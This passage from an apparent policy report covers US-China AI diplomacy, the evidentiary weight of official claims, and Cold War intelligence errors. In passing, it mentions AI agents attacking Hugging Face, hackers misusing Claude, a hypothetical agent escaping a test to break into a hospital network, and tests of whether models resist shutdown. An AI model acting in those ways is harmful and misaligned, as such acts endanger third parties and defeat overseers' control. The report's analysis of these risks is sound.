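| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | States that want their own rules | In favor | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| State safety laws, such as California's SB 53 | Large American developers | Against | Enacted in several states |

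Citing China as a threat has worked best for measures that mainly burden China or require little of American developers. It has worked poorly for establishing binding duties in the United States. The June suspension of Fable 5 is an exception, but it did not create a lasting standard that other developers could read and follow.

The state laws don't fit either theory. Despite industry warnings about China, California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois and California both passed AI laws in 2026. State lawmakers may find these warnings less persuasive because foreign policy isn't their job and their voters have other worries about AI. The content of the laws may matter too. SB 53's disclosure duties barely slow developers down, so its supporters could answer the race argument without denying that there is a race. The defeat of the ten-year ban on state AI laws shows that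 the argument can fail in Congress as well.

### Does the public respond to it?

No published survey experiment seems to have measured whether mentioning China changes support for AI safety rules. The closest may be a 2018 experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. As part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, they showed randomly chosen groups different messages about an AI arms race with China. The experiment asked about military investment and international cooperation, not about rules for developers.

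In a better experiment, researchers would describe the same testing rule to everyone and tell a random half that China is close behind. They would then ask separately about rules for American developers, restrictions on Chinese models and joint rules with Beijing, because the message could raise support for one and lower it for another. If about half of the public supported a rule, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. The result might still not apply to senators, who hear from lobbyists as well as voters.

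### From sanctions threats to an incident channel

In July 2026 it seemed the accusations might prevent cooperation from starting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over Kimi K3, and Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both an AI dialogue planned for September and the meeting between Trump and Xi on the 24th. He said this depended on how many companies Washington targeted and how severely.

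The talks went ahead, and on 20 September, twelve days after the American agencies' advisory on distillation, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the negotiators did not discuss chip controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to China's account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump at the summit a few days later that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

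The leaders signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries and extended their trade truce by two months. Beijing therefore had reasons unrelated to AI for attending.

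Washington kept adding pressure afterwards. It sanctioned five Chinese entities in October over the theft of Google's secrets. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries whose data centers would need licenses. Beijing objected to both measures but still hosted Trump.

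This record shows that pressure on Chinese AI does not always end cooperation. But it doesn't refute Triolo's warning, because Washington did not sanction Moonshot or any other leading developer before the September summit, and the October sanctions mainly targeted an investment firm and a small startup.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Describing the American plans on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

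ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the September texts side by side. The November accounts are harder to compare because they come from Bessent, Trump and Chinese state media.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
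| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI always remains under human control |
| Rules, November | Both leaders want "moderate regulations" | Xi wants more communication and coordination on safety risks |

Some differences are minor. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's text kept "AI". The difference over military decisions matters much more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according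 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's remarks on AI in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mention human control in general but not military decisions.

The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent, since military decisions could fall under AI in general. But it leaves Beijing free to say it never made the narrower promise.

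Even Bessent's version is unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover the choice of a supply route, while the second might allow a drone to shoot down another drone on its own. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a list of 100 targets in a minute is technically involved in all 100 decisions. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how human control would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

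Both militaries have reasons to interpret such a promise loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). An earlier understanding, from the Biden administration, was much narrower but easier to define, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

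Trump was meanwhile telling other leaders that he would not accept international rules. Accounts of his speech in Shenzhen differ on a key word. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* and VOA report that he opposed any "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard reports the word as "robust". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international governance, which leaves room for American rules and a deal with Xi. "Robust" would also rule out strong rules at home. "Globalist" fits better with his remarks after the summit, when he called for "moderate regulations" and told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He also said that he wouldn't accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", a separate objection that would remain even if China were far behind.

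Cooperation and blame can coexist. In one CNBC interview, Bessent described the military agreement and then said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is false, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the hackers in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report used Claude. An incident dialogue will be difficult if one side's officials won't acknowledge incidents that their country's companies have disclosed.

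### What rivals can afford to share

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China. They coded each document line by line for risks and proposed remedies, then judged how closely the two countries' positions matched. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on reliability and on the need to tell users how AI systems work.

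These findings make transparency and reliability sensible topics for a first meeting, but they don't show that either government would accept limits on its developers. The researchers collected the documents, about two-thirds of them Chinese, in April 2024. One of the most important American documents was a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The two governments can also mean different things by the same word, as they do with *anquan*.

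Some topics are also safer to discuss than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols (agreed procedures).

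The incident channel comes close to a shared protocol. It need not reveal how either country builds its models, although an alert could reveal a weakness. Exchanging testing practices is riskier, and the risk depends on what is shared. A method for checking whether a model resists being shut down gives a rival little it could misuse, but a set of prompts that gets a model to write working attack code is itself dangerous.

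### When rivalry blocks cooperation and when it motivates it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the other country might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. The two countries share the last two dangers, but the first divides them because each one's defeat is the other's victory.

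Suppose each country must decide whether to skip a safety measure. Skipping it raises that country's chance of finishing first by *w* and the chance of a disaster by *q*. Finishing first instead of second is worth *V*, and a disaster would cause each country a loss of *L*. A country that considers only its own interests skips the measure if *wV* is greater than *qL*.

If *w* is 10%, *V* is 100, *q* is 2% and *L* is 300, a country that skips the safety measure can expect to gain 10 and lose 6, so each country skips it. If both skip it, their advantages cancel out, the added risk doubles to 4%, and each expects to lose 12, so both would have been better off keeping it.

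Warnings that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic raise *V*, which makes skipping the measure more attractive. If Americans thought that winning was worth only 50, skipping it would gain them 5 and lose them 6, so they would keep it even if China did not. Warnings about losing control raise *L* or *q*, which makes skipping less attractive. Amodei gives both warnings in the same essay, so the essay's net effect on a reader depends on which warning the reader finds more convincing.

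Cooperation should be easiest when *w* is close to zero, because neither country then gives up a chance of winning. This fits what has happened since September. The incident channel hardly affects who leads, and both governments put it in writing. The promise to keep humans in military decisions, which could slow a country down in battle, is vague and unwritten. A coordinated slowdown would directly affect who leads, and neither government has agreed to one. Trump's general dislike of regulation would explain part of this pattern without any model.

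Distrust can also be a reason to cooperate. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials who already expect American attacks might mistake this for one. An ally would be more likely to assume an accident, so rivals have a greater need for a direct line of communication. A call from American officials could help, but only if Chinese officials believed them, and the Americans would have to admit that their own country's AI was responsible.

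Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. Shared testing methods could reduce that risk by giving them similar estimates. But a government that learned it was far behind might become more afraid, so it would be safest for the two governments to start by sharing how models fail rather than how powerful they are. Trump and Xi could take this up in December, when they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

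## How can a reader weigh one claim against another?

Few readers can inspect Anthropic's logs or a Chinese lab's unpublished test results. But anyone can put the same six questions to a claim, whichever country it comes from:

1. What exactly is the claim? "China copied American AI" could mean that one startup broke Anthropic's terms of use, or that the Communist Party ordered the copying. The claim is clear enough once a reader can say what would show it to be false.
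2. Who could verify it? Anyone with the hardware can repeat a jailbreak test on an open-weight model. Only Anthropic, and the people it chose to tell, could check who was behind the GTG-1002 hacking campaign.
3. Has anyone without a stake done so? Complete neutrality is rare in this dispute, so the best confirmation may come from someone who would have preferred the opposite result.
4. Did both sides face the same test? CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added filters and the closed American models with them, which limits what the comparison can show.
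5. Does the speaker lose by saying it? A costly statement is better evidence of sincerity than a free one, though a sincere speaker can be wrong.
6. What would the speaker have said if the claim were false? If the answer is "the same thing", the statement is hardly evidence at all.

The questions about the speaker come last because a good independent test makes them nearly irrelevant. A reader who starts with motives can dismiss almost every claim in this dispute, including the true ones.

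### How far should one report move a reader?

A reader can answer the sixth question numerically by estimating how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a ratio of 10 means it is strong. Multiplying the reader's initial odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

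This example uses invented numbers. A company reports that a competitor's model gives out dangerous information about biology. A reader with no idea whether this is true starts at even odds, 1 to 1. The company would probably publish the report if it were true, with probability 0.9. It could also publish the report if it were false, with probability 0.6, because it has a commercial interest and careless testing could make a safe model look dangerous. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability that the report is true.

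Suppose an independent laboratory then repeats the test and gets the same result, which would happen with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 8, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the laboratory had failed to get the same result, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.9, and the reader's confidence in the claim would have dropped to 25%.

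The same two reports affect people who started with other opinions like this:

| Starting belief | After the company's report | After the replication |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |

The company's report barely reduces the disagreement between the skeptic and the believer, but the replication reduces it a lot, even though neither person has changed their opinion of the company.

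The multiplication works only if the second piece of evidence doesn't depend on the first. Ten newspapers that repeat the company's report add no evidence. Partial independence is harder to quantify. CAISI's results supported what Anthropic had said about DeepSeek's R1, but CAISI belongs to a department that wants American companies to win. A reader who puts the probability that such a tester would confirm a false claim at 0.3 instead of 0.1 ends up at 4 to 1, or 80%, which is still well above 60%.

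The probabilities are guesses, so the final figure is no more exact than they are. The exercise is most useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, they may agree about everything except how often a company like Anthropic would publish a false alarm, and they can then look for evidence on that point.

### "Likely" and "high confidence"

American intelligence agencies distinguish between likelihood, or how probable something is, and confidence, or how good the grounds for that judgement are. Suppose one person has counted 50 red and 50 black balls into a jar, and another knows only that the jar holds both colors. Both might put the chance of drawing red at 50%. If ten draws in a row came out red, with each ball put back before the next draw, the second person should change the estimate a lot and the first hardly at all.

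The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. It also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that this is likely" is easy to misread as near certainty, when it means that good sources support a probability that could be as low as 55%.

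When an official accusation uses the word "likely", a reader can check which part of the claim it applies to and how much doubt it leaves. In the September advisory on distillation, it applied only to the Chinese government's awareness. If agencies use the word as the directive defines it, and judge well, between 20 and 45 of every 100 things they call likely will turn out to be false.

Each further inference adds doubt. Suppose it is likely that officials knew about a campaign, and likely that they approved of it if they knew. If "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, the chance that they both knew and approved is between 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A headline that changes "likely aware" to "Beijing's campaign" adds at least one such inference.

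The directive binds the intelligence agencies but excludes purely law-enforcement information, so parts of an advisory issued jointly with the FBI may not follow it. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them. Private companies can use the terms as they like, and Anthropic gave no scale when it expressed "high confidence" about GTG-1002.

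Readers can also apply some of the directive's other requirements to any accusation. Analysts are supposed to describe their sources' possible biases, consider other explanations and name developments that would change their minds. An accusation without this information may still be true, but it gives outsiders less to check.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The fear began with a successful Soviet missile test in August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, soon afterwards. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

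By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, compare it with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
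| Air Force's forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Self-interest explains part of the error. In a new estimate that August, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the director of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, since it ran America's bombers and ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. But even the Army and Navy, which had reason to play down the threat, forecast more than twice the true number. Correcting for each service's motives would therefore have improved the forecast but not made it accurate.

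The agencies also shared two mistakes. They assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely because the Soviets kept testing it, but it was too cumbersome for that. They also gave too little weight to the lack of evidence for a large program. In early 1960, analysts had not identified any operational launch sites outside the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a force of about 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The usual reply, that American spy planes had not photographed much of the country, was true, but it only made the lack of sites weaker evidence against a large program. If the chance of finding no sites was 0.3 with a large program and 0.9 with a small one (again, invented numbers), finding none favored the small program by 3 to 1.

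Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, told them in 1961 that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge program when there was almost none. The Americans had trusted the boast as if it were an admission that hurt him, but Khrushchev gained from it whether or not it was true. The same caution applies when an AI company or a government announces how powerful its own models are.

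American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and this better access settled the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. That estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force had the same new evidence but still predicted about 250.

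According to the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in service, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Americans had been right that Soviet missiles were dangerous, but wrong about which missiles and, largely, about which countries they could hit.

The estimators knew how weak their evidence was. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers on deployment but felt they had no choice because the threat was so serious. Politicians on both sides then used the estimates in public argument.

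### The Soviet biological weapons program

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about Soviet germ warfare. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons and promised that this would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise" (reprinted in Air University's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). About two years later the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and broke it from the day it took effect in 1975. The treaty did not provide for on-site inspection because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped that provision from the British draft.

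In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. When Washington accused Moscow of an accident with a biological weapon, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, quote the headline "A Germ of Lying" from the state news agency Tass, which accused the Americans of trying to speed up the arms race. Some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence for the accusation was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992).

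One of the doubters was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence. In 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Three years later Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk. The autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all of them had been downwind of the military site. Meselson published his new conclusion in 1994.

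Meselson would have done well on the question about stakes, and he changed his mind when the evidence changed. But for over a decade he had depended partly on what Soviet officials chose to show him. Independent experts need access to evidence as well as neutrality, so readers have reason to be cautious about outsiders who confirm or reject a claim about an AI lab after seeing only what the lab gave them.

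The Soviet denials were almost worthless as evidence, because Mikhail Gorbachev would have said the same thing if there had been no program. Leitenberg writes that senior American and British officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

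Accusations against a rival can also be unfounded, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the accuser is usually right. The Reagan administration's accusation against the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk held up, but in the same years it accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators eventually found that claim unsubstantiated. The Soviet Union spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons.

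American warnings about Soviet germ warfare turned out to be too mild. In *Under the Microscope*, Zabrocka (2013) mainly blames the ambiguity of the research, since a laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon. She also found that American agencies gave the subject low priority and assumed that the Soviets thought as they did.

AI programs, like biological weapons programs, are harder to verify from the outside than missiles. A satellite can photograph a data center, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a customer-service model or one that writes cyberweapons. That makes it harder to detect a hidden program and to disprove an imaginary one. Two cases are too few to establish whether observers more often miss real programs or believe in imaginary ones.

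### Is a rival government the main AI threat?

American and Chinese officials each call the other country a leading source of danger from AI. Evidence that a government has misused AI can show that it is a threat, but showing that it is the main threat requires comparing it with every other one. The others include misuse by other states, misuse by criminals and terrorists, loss of control over AI systems, and abuse of power by the companies that build them.

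Nobody can verify the whole comparison today, because it is partly a forecast. Outsiders can check parts of it, such as the Chinese government's use of AI surveillance in Xinjiang or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Using the same test for both sides is especially useful here because people can easily judge a rival by what it could do and their own government by what it intends. In January 1960 the US defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said that there was no missile gap because analysts were now looking at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do, as before. A fair comparison would cover abilities, intentions and legal limits in both countries.

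American and Chinese officials lose little at home by naming the other country as the main threat. They would probably do so even if the greater danger came from their own country's companies, so the claim should barely change a reader's mind. Amodei's warnings about AI companies, including his own, are more informative because they invite rules that would bind Anthropic.

To rank the threats, a reader has to estimate how likely each one is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it. For each threat, the table multiplies the chance of serious harm within ten years, the severity of that harm on a scale of 0 to 100, and the share of the risk that good policy could remove. Both sets of numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the ranking works.

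| Threat | Assumptions A | Score A | Assumptions B | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by states | 40% × 50 × 20% | 4 | 40% × 50 × 10% | 2 |
| Misuse by individuals | 30% × 20 × 50% | 3 | 30% × 20 × 50% | 3 |
| Loss of control | 5% × 100 × 40% | 2 | 20% × 100 × 40% | 8 |
| Abuse by companies | 50% × 10 × 20% | 1 | 50% × 10 × 20% | 1 |

Misuse by states ranks first under A and third under B, although the two sets differ in only two numbers. Someone who holds B thinks loss of control is four times as likely and outsiders have half as much influence over how states behave. Neither opinion is unreasonable on present evidence.

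The ranking also depends on what "main" means. The last factor counts if "main" means the threat most worth working on, but not if it means the greatest expected harm. Without that factor, misuse by states ties with loss of control at 20 under B. A speaker can switch between these meanings by arguing that China is the greatest danger and then concluding that most of the effort should go into containing it.

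The first row covers all states, including the reader's own. If the rival government accounts for 60% of that risk, its score under A is 2.4, below misuse by individuals. Splitting any row lowers its rank, so a fair comparison would split the other threats as finely.

Finally, the threats affect each other. Suppose that racing ahead of China cuts the chance of misuse by states from 40% to 36% but raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 8%. With the severities in the table, the first change prevents 2 points of expected harm and the second adds 3. Under these assumptions, even someone who holds A and considers misuse by states the main threat should conclude that the race would do more harm than good.
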